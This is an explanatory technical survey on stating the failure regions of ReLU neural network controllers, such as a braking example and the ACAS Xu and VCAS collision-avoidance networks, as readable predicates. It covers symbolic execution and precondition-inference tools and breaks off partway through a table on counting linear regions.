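# Describing where neural network controllers fail: readable predicates for the inputs that violate safety properties

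## Neural controllers, safety properties and failure regions

A neural controller is a neural network that maps the observed state of a physical system to a control action. For a car, the state might be its speed and its distance from an obstacle, and the action a change of speed. Researchers have used such networks to control self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft. The network learns its control rule from a set of examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers until it roughly reproduces them, but the examples specify the desired behaviour only at separate points. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin et al., 2020) gives this as one reason why the usual way of certifying aircraft software does not work for neural controllers, since certification requires a full specification of each component and a set of examples does not provide one.

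Engineers can often state a safety property, which is a statement of what must never happen, such as a car hitting a wall or two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other. A controller that violates a safety property usually does so on a whole set of states, called the failure region, because neighbouring inputs mostly pass through the same arithmetic. The aim of the work described here is to state the failure region as a predicate, a true-or-false condition on named variables, such as "speed is above 10". Symbolic execution already does this for ordinary software by finding a logical condition on the inputs that lead down each failing path through a program.

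### How a ReLU network computes an action

Most networks in this field are ReLU networks. The input is the state, given as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds them up, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, except that the output layer doesn't apply ReLU.

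Clavière and colleagues work through a small example in which two hidden neurons receive the input values 1 and 2. One neuron computes −1·1 + 4·2 + 5 = 12 and outputs 12. The other computes 3·1 − 8·2 + 6 = −7 and outputs 0. The network's output is then −0.5·12 + 1·0 + 2 = −4.

Each ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, where the whole network reduces to a single affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In the tiny case, with inputs x₁ and x₂, the pattern is "on, off" and the function is 0.5·x₁ − 2·x₂ − 0.5.

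Some controllers use the network's output directly as the action. Others produce a score for each available action, and a separate step picks the action with the best score.

### The braking example

A controller with two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. A car drives towards a wall. The gap *d* lies between 0 and 20 metres and the speed *v* between 0 and 15 metres per second. Once a second the controller cuts the speed by

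u = ReLU(v − d + 2) − ReLU(v − 8).

The car then travels for one second at speed v − u, so the new gap is d − v + u. A negative gap means the car has hit the wall, which counts as a failure.

When d = 5 and v = 12, the first neuron gives 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 and the second gives 12 − 8 = 4, so the speed is cut by 9 − 4 = 5. The car then travels 7 metres when only 5 are available, leaving a gap of −2. At a speed of 7 with the same initial gap, the first neuron gives 4 and the second stays off, leaving a gap of 2 metres after one second. The first neuron alone would make a tolerable controller. The second neuron reduces braking at speeds above 8, and in some states it makes the cut negative, so the car speeds up.

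### The aircraft networks

Published tests of these methods mostly use networks for aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu is a system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers stored the score of every advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for existing avionics, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks to approximate it. The most commonly tested version has 45 networks and takes up about 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), two angles and two speeds. VCAS,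 or VerticalCAS, is a related open-source system that advises climbs and descents. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) introduced it as a highly simplified policy, loosely based on an early prototype of a system for commercial aircraft. It has nine advisories and one network for each previous advisory. Each network takes four inputs: relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The VCAS networks that Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) examined in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* have five hidden layers of 25 neurons, and the event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and less than 100 feet of vertical separation at the same moment.

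### One decision and the whole run

A safety property can concern a single output of the network. One of the best-known ACAS Xu properties requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can check this property with the network alone, because it constrains only the inputs and outputs of one execution.

Collision avoidance, by contrast, is a requirement on the closed loop of controller and physical system, in which each action affects the controller's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that a network may satisfy all the listed properties of single decisions and still cause a collision, because turning takes time and the advisory may change a second later. Their search of the closed loop usually found a collision in less than a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors,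 instant compliance with advisories and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one case, the controlled aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

In the braking example, too, a property of one decision can hold while the property of the whole run fails. Suppose the car starts at d = 18 and v = 11. The first neuron is off, the second gives 3, and the cut is −3, so the car speeds up to 14. It ends the second 4 metres from the wall, so the one-second property holds. At d = 4 and v = 14, the controller cuts the speed by 12 − 6 = 6, to 8. The car would then travel 8 metres, which takes d to −4, so it hits the wall. The starting state is therefore in the failure region for the run but not in the one for a single decision.

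An engineer who wants to describe failures first has to choose between describing the network inputs that lead to a violation in a single decision and the starting states that lead to a violation during a run. Finding those starting states requires a model of the physics, so the result depends on that model's assumptions.

### Why a region tells more than a counterexample

Verification tools usually return either a proof or a counterexample, which is one concrete input on which the property fails. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives a counterexample for VCAS in which the network calls for a descent at 1,500 feet per minute or more just after an advisory to climb at that rate. This is certainly a fault, but a single case doesn't show how large the failure region is or which variables cause the failure. Similarly, the failing state d = 5, v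 = 12 in the braking example doesn't show whether the gap was too short or the speed too high.

Even a large set of counterexamples can miss part of a failure region. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, which produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs. In all of these collisions, the own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second. Their systematic search, which worked backwards from collisions, found one at 882 feet per second. The predicate "the own aircraft is slower than 453 feet per second" would therefore fit every simulated failure and be easy to read, but it would be badly wrong about the speeds at which collisions can occur.

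Average accuracy can also mislead, because it mostly reflects the far more numerous states where no turn is needed. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the tables, entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of "clear of conflict" entries, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of the entries that call for a turn, where the advisory matters most. A wrong advisory does not necessarily lead to a collision, since a different turn may also keep the aircraft apart, and Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen found that their networks did as well as the table in simulated flight.

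A description of the failure region has several uses, each with different requirements. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) mentions debugging, extra training data aimed at the weak spots, and recovery strategies that steer a deployed system away from risky states. For debugging, a rough pattern may be enough. Clavière and colleagues proved ACAS Xu safe from 90.3 per cent of the starting states in a restricted scenario with fixed speeds and equal altitudes. The proof failed most often for intruders approaching from the left or right, and less often for those straight ahead. This pattern suggests where to look and where to gather new training data, but it doesn't establish that collisions occur there, because a failed proof may only mean that the method was too coarse.

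A runtime guard monitors the system in operation and hands control to something safer when the state enters the described set. The guard must miss as few failures as possible, because a missed failure may destroy an aircraft, while a false alarm only reduces performance. A limit on use must also be short enough to put in a manual. Bak and Tran obtained such a limit for ACAS Xu. They proved that no collision occurs when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that first rounds the state to a grid. The original system could still allow a collision at 964 feet per second. The predicate is short, but few drones could operate within it, because 1,000 feet per second is faster than an airliner's cruising speed.

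### Coverage, purity and size

Call the failure region F and the described set B. Two ratios of volume measure how well they match:

coverage = volume of (F ∩ B) / volume of F

purity = volume of (F ∩ B) / volume of B

Coverage is the share of the failure region that the description includes, and purity is the share of the described set that fails. Marzari and colleagues define coverage the same way and use an error rate equal to one minus the purity. A description that lies wholly inside the failure region is an under-approximation and has 100 per cent purity. One that contains the whole failure region is an over-approximation and has 100 per cent coverage. An under-approximation suits an engineer who wants states that certainly fail, while an over-approximation suits a guard.

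The size of a description is harder to measure. Most authors count its pieces, but this ignores the number of conditions in each piece, which also matters to a reader. A piece may be a polytope, which is a set bounded by linear inequalities, or a box, which is a polytope defined by one interval for each variable. Boxes are easier to read because each condition, such as "speed between 12 and 15", involves only one variable, whereas a slanting side combines several variables in one inequality.

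The braking example shows how the three measures interfere with each other. The exact one-second failure region takes up 28 per cent of the rectangle of possible states and has one slanting edge. Here is how four descriptions made of boxes compare with it:

| Description | Boxes | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above 10 | 1 | 100% | 84% |
| Speed above 10 and gap below 12 | 1 | 71% | 100% |
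| The same, or speed above 12 and gap from 12 to 16 | 2 | 86% | 100% |
| The same, or speed above 14 and gap from 16 to 20 | 3 | 90% | 100% |

"Speed above 10" covers every failure, but it also includes states such as d = 18, v = 11, which do not fail in the first second. Adding a limit on the gap removes every false alarm but misses more than a quarter of the failures. More boxes recover some of these, with diminishing gains: the second box adds 14 percentage points of coverage and the third adds 5. No finite number of boxes can cover every failure without false alarms, because boxes have no slanting sides. A polytope could follow the edge of the failure region exactly, but would need a condition that combines speed and gap.

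The trade-off between accuracy and readability is worse for larger networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built a runtime guard for VCAS by running the networks on every point of a grid and storing each point where the advisory differed from the original table. The networks matched the table on 97.77 per cent of the points. The list of remaining points has perfect coverage and purity on the grid, but it has roughly 800,000 entries and takes up 221 mebibytes, while the networks take up less than 2. The list works as a guard but is too long for a person to read.

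Over-approximations also trade accuracy against size. Katz and colleagues divided the VCAS input space into cells and recorded every advisory the network might issue within each cell. To be safe, they had to assume that any of those advisories could occur anywhere in the cell. Large cells therefore overstate the danger, while using smaller cells requires more of them, in the worst case exponentially more as the number of inputs grows. Splitting cells only near the boundaries between advisories cut the computation from an estimated 16,000 seconds to 656, which makes small cells practical to compute but no easier to read.

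Compact descriptions exist for small networks. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses 6 to 18 polytopes per network to describe the states where a chosen VCAS advisory scores highest. Each network has a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. Even so, 18 polytopes in four variables are a lot for a reader to take in.

The volume of the failure region is hard to compute beyond toy examples, so researchers commonly estimate it by drawing random inputs and counting failures. Such percentages also give every state equal weight, so a description may cover 95 per cent of the failure region but omit the part that aircraft enter every day.

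## How symbolic execution turns a failing path into a readable predicate

In ordinary software, a failure can mostly be described using conditions already in the code. Programmers write branches that test conditions such as "the gap is below 10 metres", and an input fails because it meets some combination of them. Symbolic execution, a technique from the 1970s, finds that combination. It runs the program on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs and records what each branch requires of those symbols. The requirements along one path, joined by "and", form the path condition. An input follows the path if and only if it meets this condition.

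### Four paths through a braking program

Suppose a programmer writes a controller by hand for the car from the previous section, with the same ranges for the gap d and the speed v.

```
1  if v > 8:
2      turn on the warning light
3  if d < 10:
4      v = v / 2
5  assert v <= d
```

The assertion fails exactly when the car would hit the wall within the next second.

Symbolic execution starts with d = D and v = V, where D and V stand for the unknown starting values. At line 1, V > 8 may be true or false, so the engine copies its state. One copy adds V > 8 to its path condition and the other adds V ≤ 8. Line 3 splits each copy by whether D < 10. In the copies where D < 10, line 4 sets v to the expression V/2.

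The assertion acts as one more branch. If line 4 has run, the assertion fails when V/2 > D, that is, when V > 2D. Otherwise v still holds V, and the assertion fails when V > D.

After each split, the engine passes the new path condition to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or shows that none exist. If none exist, no input can follow the path and the engine drops it. Here are the four ways to reach a failed assertion:

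| Branches taken | Assertion fails when | Solver result |
|---|---|---|
| V > 8 and D < 10 | V > 2D | Possible, e.g. D = 5, V = 12 |
| V ≤ 8 and D < 10 | V > 2D | Possible, e.g. D = 3, V = 8 |
| V > 8 and D ≥ 10 | V > D | Possible, e.g. D = 10, V = 12 |
| V ≤ 8 and D ≥ 10 | V > D | Impossible |

The three possible path conditions, joined by "or", describe the failure region exactly. The condition V > 2D comes from combining the assertion with the assignment on line 4. It appears nowhere in the code, so searching the program text for likely conditions would not find it.

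### Why the raw conditions are hard to read

The path condition for D = 5, V = 12 is V > 8, D < 10 and V > 2D. Even in this small program, that is more than a reader needs. The constraint V > 8 is irrelevant because it only records that the warning light came on. D < 10 is redundant because the speed is at most 15, so V > 2D already implies a gap below 7.5 metres.

Loops make the problem much worse, because every iteration adds its own constraints. *DySy* (Csallner, Tillmann and Smaragdakis, 2008) gives the example of a method that searches an array for a number. When the method looks for 0 in an array of five nonzero numbers, the path condition fixes the array's length at 5 and includes a separate inequality for each element. An array of six nonzero numbers would produce a different condition, although the method does the same thing.

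*When does my program fail?* (Rößler, Orso and Zeller, 2011) examines a failing test for Joda-Time, a Java library for dates and times. The test is a few lines long, but it runs 5,711 statements in 367 methods. Its path condition has 89 constraints, some with around 2,000 subexpressions. A useful description would state in one line that the failure occurs on days when the clocks change at midnight.

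### Finding the relevant constraints from one failing run

Rößler and colleagues simplify a path condition by experiment. Their algorithm takes one failing input, collects its path condition, and tests the constraints one at a time. For each constraint, it uses a solver to find an input that violates this constraint but meets the others, and runs the program on that input. There are three possible outcomes:

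- The original failure occurs again. The constraint is irrelevant, and the algorithm drops it.
- A different failure occurs. The algorithm keeps the constraint as an enabling condition, which an input must meet to be valid and get as far as the original failure.
- The program runs correctly. The algorithm keeps the constraint as a failure condition.

In the braking program, the algorithm might start from D = 5, V = 12 and negate V > 8. The solver could return D = 3, V = 8, where the car still hits the wall, so the algorithm drops V > 8. Negating V > 2D could give D = 5, V = 8, which is safe, so the algorithm keeps V > 2D. Negating D < 10 gives no solution, because a gap of 10 metres or more would require a speed above 20. The algorithm postpones constraints of this kind until it has dropped others. Postponing D < 10 doesn't help here, but an ordinary simplifier could remove it as redundant.

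The simplified path condition is "the speed is more than twice the gap". It covers 82 per cent of the failure region, compared with 59 per cent for the raw path condition, and neither produces a false alarm. Removing an irrelevant constraint makes a description both shorter and more general, whereas covering more of the region with the boxes in the previous section required more boxes.

Rößler and colleagues' main example is a program that rejects a valid credit card number. The program accepts Discover cards that start with 650, but the issuer has since widened the prefix to 65. The path condition constrains all sixteen digits and includes a long nested sum from the checksum that detects mistyped numbers. The algorithm drops the constraints from formatting the number for display, then replaces the checksum constraints with the name of the method that produced them, `isValidCardNumber`. The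 final description is that the number is valid, starts with 65 and has a third digit other than 0. It is short largely because the programmer put the checksum in a separate, clearly named method.

The procedure can make mistakes because it bases each decision on a single new run. Starting from D = 10, V = 12, the algorithm might negate D ≥ 10 and get D = 5, V = 12 from the solver. The car hits the wall in this run too, so the algorithm would drop D ≥ 10 and keep V > D. The result would wrongly include D = 9, V = 10, where the car halves its speed and travels only 5 metres. Rößler and colleagues describe a similar error with conditions that contain "or". If a program fails when x < y or x > 10, a run with x < y never evaluates x > 10. When the algorithm negates x < y, the solver may choose an x above 10. The program still fails, so the algorithm discards x < y as irrelevant.

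Their evaluation was also preliminary. The prototype couldn't finish the Joda-Time case because the solver didn't support some mathematical operators in the constraints.

### Sufficient, necessary and exact conditions

A condition is sufficient for failure if every input that meets it fails. It is necessary for failure if every failing input meets it. An exact condition is both. In the terms of the previous section, a sufficient condition describes an under-approximation of the failure region and a necessary condition an over-approximation. The braking program has short examples of each:

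| Condition | Relation to failure | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed more than twice the gap | Sufficient | 82% | 100% |
| Speed greater than the gap | Necessary | 100% | 61% |
| Speed more than twice the gap, or gap at least 10 and speed greater than the gap | Exact | 100% | 100% |

Much of the software literature instead describes preconditions, the conditions under which a program runs correctly. A precondition is the negation of a failure description, so negating a sufficient precondition gives a necessary condition for failure, and negating a necessary precondition gives a sufficient one. "The speed is at most the gap" is a sufficient precondition because it guarantees one second without a crash. "The speed is at most twice the gap" is a necessary precondition because violating it guarantees a crash.

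Cousot, Cousot and colleagues argue in *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions* (2013) that automatic tools should suggest necessary preconditions. An early version of their tool, a checker for Microsoft's .NET programs, suggested sufficient ones. Professional programmers reported these suggestions as bugs because they ruled out inputs on which the program worked. A necessary precondition never rules out such inputs, although it may allow some that cause failures.

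They then ran the revised tool on four large .NET libraries. It gave warnings for 20,430 methods and found a necessary precondition for 12,992 of them. In 5,489 methods, the preconditions removed every warning, so they were also sufficient. For the remaining methods, a programmer gets a correct but possibly incomplete account of what goes wrong.

If a program makes random choices, an exact condition separating safe inputs from failing ones may not exist. Cousot and colleagues give the example of a loop that runs past the end of an array unless a random choice stops it first. No input guarantees success, so the only sufficient precondition is "false", which rejects every input. The necessary precondition that their tool finds rejects only empty arrays, for which failure is certain.

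### Combining many test runs

One failing run follows only one path, so its condition may miss other ways to fail. Csallner and colleagues collect path conditions from a whole test suite whose runs represent normal use. Their tool, DySy, joins these conditions with "or" to form a precondition, and any input outside it is suspect. For a program without loops, the suspect inputs include every failing input, but also those that follow safe paths the tests missed. If no test of the braking program started with a gap of 10 metres or more, DySy's precondition would exclude all such states, however slow the car.

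DySy approximates loops by treating the loop counter as an unknown number, keeping only the latest outcome of each test inside the loop, and ignoring the condition that ended the loop. For the array search, the resulting predicate refers to some position in the array instead of listing all five. This makes it shorter, but it no longer describes exactly the inputs that follow the path.

Csallner and colleagues compared DySy with Daikon, a tool that fits fixed templates such as "x is greater than 0" to values observed during tests. A person first wrote down 27 properties that a good description of a small stack class should contain. DySy found 20 of them and Daikon found 19. Under a looser standard for when two objects count as equal, DySy found 25 and Daikon found all 27. DySy's output was much more concise than Daikon's, with 133 distinct subexpressions against 316, while the person's list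 had 89. One of Daikon's extra properties used a bit-shift operation to relate the top of the stack to its default capacity, which was true in every test but uninformative to a programmer.

### Pruning across failing paths

Astorga, Srisakaokul and colleagues (2018), in *PreInfer*, use failing and passing tests together. Their tool starts with the last constraint in each failing path condition, which expresses the violated assertion in terms of the inputs. It then works backwards and keeps an earlier constraint only if it does one of two jobs:

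- Without it, the program would not reach the assertion.
- Without it, the program could reach the assertion, but the assertion would place a different condition on the inputs.

In the braking program, D < 10 decides whether the assertion compares the gap with the full speed or half of it. To check a constraint, PreInfer looks for another test that followed the same path up to that constraint's branch and then went the other way. Finally, it joins the shortened conditions for the failing paths with "or" and negates the result to get a precondition.

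This pruning doesn't remove constraints that loops generate. Suppose a method adds up the lengths of the strings in an array and crashes at a missing one. If the third string is missing, the path condition also requires the first two to be present, and pruning keeps those constraints because the program needed both strings to reach the third. PreInfer handles such cases with two templates. It writes "some element has the property" if only the last element the loop visited has the faulty property, and "all elements have the property" if every visited element has it. In this example, the crash condition becomes "some string in the array is missing", whatever the length of the array.

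Astorga and colleagues used Pex, a Microsoft test generator based on symbolic execution, to find 188 places where C# code could throw an exception. Of these, 123 came from regression tests for the checker that Cousot and colleagues worked on, 54 from two open-source projects and 11 from a software verification competition. The comparison included DySy and FixIt, which negates the last constraint. Astorga and colleagues judged each precondition by hand against one they had written.

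| Tool | Exact | Too strict (blocks some safe inputs) | Too lenient (misses some failures) | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreInfer | 160 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| DySy | 80 | 63 | 13 | 32 |
| FixIt | 67 | 62 | 5 | 54 |

PreInfer's preconditions were also shorter than DySy's. Astorga and colleagues measured length by counting logical connectives and quantifiers (words such as "some" and "all"). They subtracted the length of the hand-written condition and divided the result by that same length, so a score of 0 means the same length and 1 means twice the length. PreInfer averaged 10 and DySy 94. Where both tools found an exact precondition, PreInfer averaged 0.8 and DySy 60. FixIt's conditions were shorter still, but they were often wrong because a single constraint was not enough.

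PreInfer did much worse on exceptions inside or after a loop, where it was exact for 61 of 87, than on those before any loop, where it was exact for 99 of 101. Of the 33 cases that needed "some" or "all", it solved 17, while DySy and FixIt solved none. It also did better on the regression tests, with 115 of 123, than on the open-source projects, with 42 of 54. The regression tests make up most of the total, so the overall figure of 85 per cent probably overstates how well the method works.

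Some of PreInfer's failures occur because it compares constraints as text, so it treats s[j + 1] and s[1 + j] as different elements. It also produces nothing if Pex can't generate a passing test.

### Summarising a loop with counters

Templates work only for loops that fit them. Cousot and colleagues describe a method that searches an array for 3 without checking where the array ends. Following the loop for one iteration gives "the first element is 3", a second iteration adds "or the second element is 3", and so on. However long this list grows, it never covers every array on which the method succeeds, because the exact precondition is "some element is 3".

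Strejček and Trtík (2011), in *Abstracting Path Conditions*, propose a more general way to avoid listing iterations. Their example is a loop that adds 1 to a variable k for each array element equal to 1. The program reaches a certain line only if k exceeds 12 after the loop. The loop body has two paths, one for elements equal to 1 and one for all others. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be the number of times the program takes each path. After the loop, the array index has increased by κ₁ + κ₂ and k has increased by κ₁, whatever the order of the elements. A single formula with these counters therefore covers every possible number of iterations.

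The formula is necessary for reaching the line but generally not sufficient. When the algorithm can't express a variable through the counters, it marks the value as unknown and leaves out every test that depends on it. It also doesn't check that the requirements for different iterations are consistent. In one example, a loop switches a variable between 1 and 2 forever, so no input reaches the line after it, but the algorithm's condition for reaching that line is "true", which every input satisfies.

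Strejček and Trtík intended these conditions for test generators that have difficulty reaching a particular line. On each of seven small benchmarks, their prototype took less than 5 seconds to find an input that reaches the line or to prove that none exists. Pex took between 5 seconds and more than an hour, but Strejček and Trtík call the comparison unfair to Pex because it tries to cover the whole program. The formulas are hard for people to read because they nest quantifiers. They are also hard for solvers to handle. On the most complex benchmark, the solver ran out of memory until Strejček and Trtík limited each counter to 25 and wrote out the cases separately.

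### Work since 2025

Some recent tools help a programmer explore the failing path instead of compressing it into a formula. *Gillian Debugging* (2026) presents a debugger that displays the tree of symbolic paths and lets the programmer open the node where verification failed. In its worked example, a function should return the length of a list. At the failing node, the returned value doesn't match the length, and the programmer can use the symbolic state to find the cause, a missing instruction to increase a counter. The debugger keeps the trees small by verifying each function separately.

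*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) instead uses language models to turn a written bug report into three conditions: which inputs trigger the bug, what goes wrong inside the program, and what the user sees. In one report, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, failed to evaluate one function applied to the result of another. The condition inside the program was that a function's argument is itself a function, which is close to a description of the cause.

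The conditions are executable, so the system can test them on many generated inputs. Kang and colleagues measured accuracies of 85.7 per cent for the input conditions, 79.7 per cent for the internal ones and 79.0 per cent for the visible symptoms. Passing these tests doesn't prove a condition correct, so these descriptions lack the guarantee of a path condition. *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025) also pairs language models with many generated test inputs, to find the weakest precondition, the one that admits every safe input and no failing one.

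Language models have been less reliable at the solver's task, which is to find an input that follows a given path through a program. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested them on Python programs. They succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time on most path lengths above 50 branch conditions. The models tested included DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones may do better.

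A tool can also infer a condition without reading the code. Alhazen, for example, learns failure conditions from test inputs. *A Query-Based Constraint Acquisition Approach for Enhanced Precision in Program Precondition Inference* (Menguy, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts with a list of candidate constraints and chooses each new test so that its result rules out some combinations of them. On a C function that searches one array for elements of another, the tool found the exact precondition with 45 tests in 172 seconds. Daikon did not find it with 10,000 random tests. The tool guarantees the weakest precondition only if the candidate constraints can express it and every test run finishes.

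### What a short description depends on

All methods that start from path conditions need the number of distinct failing paths to be small, at least after simplification. The braking program has three failing paths, which reduce to two. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) explains that n two-way branches can produce up to 2ⁿ paths, and that a loop whose length depends on the input can produce infinitely many. Each of the 300 ReLU neurons in an ACAS Xu network acts as a two-way branch, so the network could have up to 2³⁰⁰ paths.

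Symbolic execution engines for ordinary programs limit what they explore. Most set a maximum number of loop iterations. *Verifying a Sparse Matrix Algorithm Using Symbolic Execution* (2025) limits the size of the data, relying on the "small scope hypothesis" that almost all bugs show up on some small input. *Empc* (2025) selects a small set of paths that together cover all of the code. These shortcuts suit a search for bugs, where one failing input is enough, but a description of the failure region built with them would omit every failing path that the engine skipped.

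The solver must also be able to solve the constraints. Linear inequalities such as V > 2D are fairly easy, but Rößler and colleagues list hashing functions, network access and databases among the things their approach can't handle. If the solver fails on a constraint, the algorithm can't determine whether that constraint is relevant, so it keeps it in the description.

Finally, the variables need names that mean something to the reader. "The speed is more than twice the gap" is readable because speed and gap are inputs with a physical meaning. The credit card description depends on names even more, since `isValidCardNumber` replaces constraints on all sixteen digits. Without that method, the condition would be equally correct but much harder to read.

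## Treating a neural network as a program with many paths

To apply symbolic execution to a ReLU network, researchers first rewrite the network as an ordinary program with one if-else branch for each neuron. This program is in some ways easier to analyse than most software because it has no loops, every branch condition is a linear inequality, and every run passes through the same number of branches. But it can have an enormous number of paths, and its intermediate values have no meaningful names.

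### From neurons to branches

*On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) describes a ReLU neuron as an if-else statement that returns the neuron's weighted sum if it is at least zero and returns zero otherwise. Both branches give the same result when the sum is exactly zero, so the output of a ReLU network never jumps at a branch. The output of the hand-written braking program in the previous section does jump, because the program halves the speed as soon as the gap drops below 10 metres.

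*Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) shows how to translate a network of any size into a program. Each layer becomes an assignment that computes all its weighted sums, followed by one `if` per neuron that replaces a negative sum with zero. A layer of n neurons needs only n `if` statements, but there are up to 2ⁿ paths through them.

Here is the braking controller from the first section in this form:

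```
1  a = v - d + 2
2  if a <= 0: a = 0
3  b = v - 8
4  if b <= 0: b = 0
5  u = a - b
6  assert d - v + u >= 0
```

Lines 1 to 5 are the network, and line 6 is the safety property for one second of driving.

### Solving the braking example

Line 2 splits the inputs by whether d < v + 2, and line 4 splits them by whether v > 8. The program therefore has four paths, one for each activation pattern. On each path, u is an affine function of d and v, and substituting that function into line 6 gives the new gap.

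| First neuron | Second neuron | Path condition | Speed cut u | New gap | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | d ≥ v + 2 and v ≤ 8 | 0 | d − v | Never |
| On | Off | d < v + 2 and v ≤ 8 | v − d + 2 | 2 | Never |
| On | On | d < v + 2 and v > 8 | 10 − d | 10 − v | v > 10 |
| Off | On | d ≥ v + 2 and v > 8 | 8 − v | d − 2v + 8 | d < 2v − 8 |

With both neurons off, the car doesn't brake, but it starts with at least 2 metres to spare. With only the first neuron on, it brakes just enough to leave exactly 2 metres. With both on, the initial gap cancels out and the new gap is 10 − v. For the state d = 5, v = 12, which turns both neurons on, this gives −2, matching the calculation in the first section. With only the second neuron on, the car speeds up.

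The failure region therefore has two pieces. One is v > 10 and d < v + 2, where both neurons are on. The other is v + 2 ≤ d < 2v − 8, where only the second is on. The second piece also requires v > 10, since otherwise v + 2 would not be below 2v − 8. The pieces meet along the line d = v + 2, and together they form a single predicate:

v > 10 and d < 2v − 8.

The domain is 20 by 15, or 300 units of area. The two pieces take up 72.5 and 11.5 units, so the predicate covers 84 units, or 28 per cent of the domain.

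The pieces merge because the first neuron's output adds to the new gap. At speeds above 8, the new gap is d − 2v + 8 plus that output, which equals the larger of d − 2v + 8 and 10 − v. The larger of two numbers is negative only if both are, so the two failure conditions combine with "and". If the controller subtracted the output instead, the new gap would be the smaller of two expressions, and the car would crash when either was negative. The failure region could then have a notch that no list of linear conditions joined by "and" can describe. Larger networks usually contain both neurons that add to the gap and neurons that subtract from it.

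A tool that simplifies one path condition at a time, as Rößler and colleagues do for ordinary programs, could miss this predicate. If it starts from d = 5, v = 12 and drops the condition on the first neuron, it gets "speed above 10", which also covers safe inputs. To find the exact predicate, it has to join the conditions from both failing paths.

### Path conditions in deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, most branch conditions refer to the outputs of earlier neurons. Fixing an activation pattern and substituting layer by layer turns them into conditions on the inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes this as follows. Let x be the list of inputs, A₁ the weights of the first layer and b₁ its constants.

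1. The first layer's sums are g₁(x) = A₁x + b₁.
2. Its outputs f₁(x) are the same sums, with zero in place of the sum for each neuron that the pattern lists as off.
3. The second layer's sums are g₂(x) = A₂f₁(x) + b₂, and so on for the remaining layers.

When the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so every sum is affine in x. The path condition contains one inequality per neuron, requiring the sum to be above zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off. The network's output is also affine in x, so a safety property that is linear in the output adds more linear inequalities in x.

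Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three neurons each. For the pattern "on, on, off" in both layers, the first layer requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0, and the second requires y − x > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. These six conditions reduce to x > 0 and y > x, and the network's output in this region is −x.

Six neurons allow 64 combinations of on and off, but only seven occur in this network. For example, two of the first-layer neurons compute y and −y, which cannot both be positive, so they are never both on. The seven patterns produce only three different affine functions, because several neighbouring regions share one. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, under which this network has between three and seven regions. Defining a region by its activation pattern gives seven. Three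 would be the more useful number for a reader, since a change of pattern that leaves the affine function the same is like the warning light in the braking program.

Schlüter and Nolte arrange the path conditions in a decision tree. Each internal node tests one linear inequality on the inputs, and each leaf holds the affine function for its region. The tree gives exactly the same output as the network for every input. Their worked example has two inputs and seven ReLU neurons, which allow 128 combinations of active and inactive neurons. After impossible paths are removed, the tree has 13 leaves.

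### How many linear regions a network can have

A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that this exponential growth rules out checking the patterns one by one.

Most of these patterns can't occur if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, not eight. More generally, a single hidden layer of n neurons with m inputs has at most

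C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an upper bound for several layers. When every hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as the network has inputs, this bound is the product of the single-layer bounds. Applied to the networks in this field, it gives:

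| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | 2ⁿ | Tighter upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking example | 2 | 1 of 2 neurons | 4 | 4 |
| VCAS, small version | 4 | 1 of 21 neurons | 2.1 million | 7,547 |
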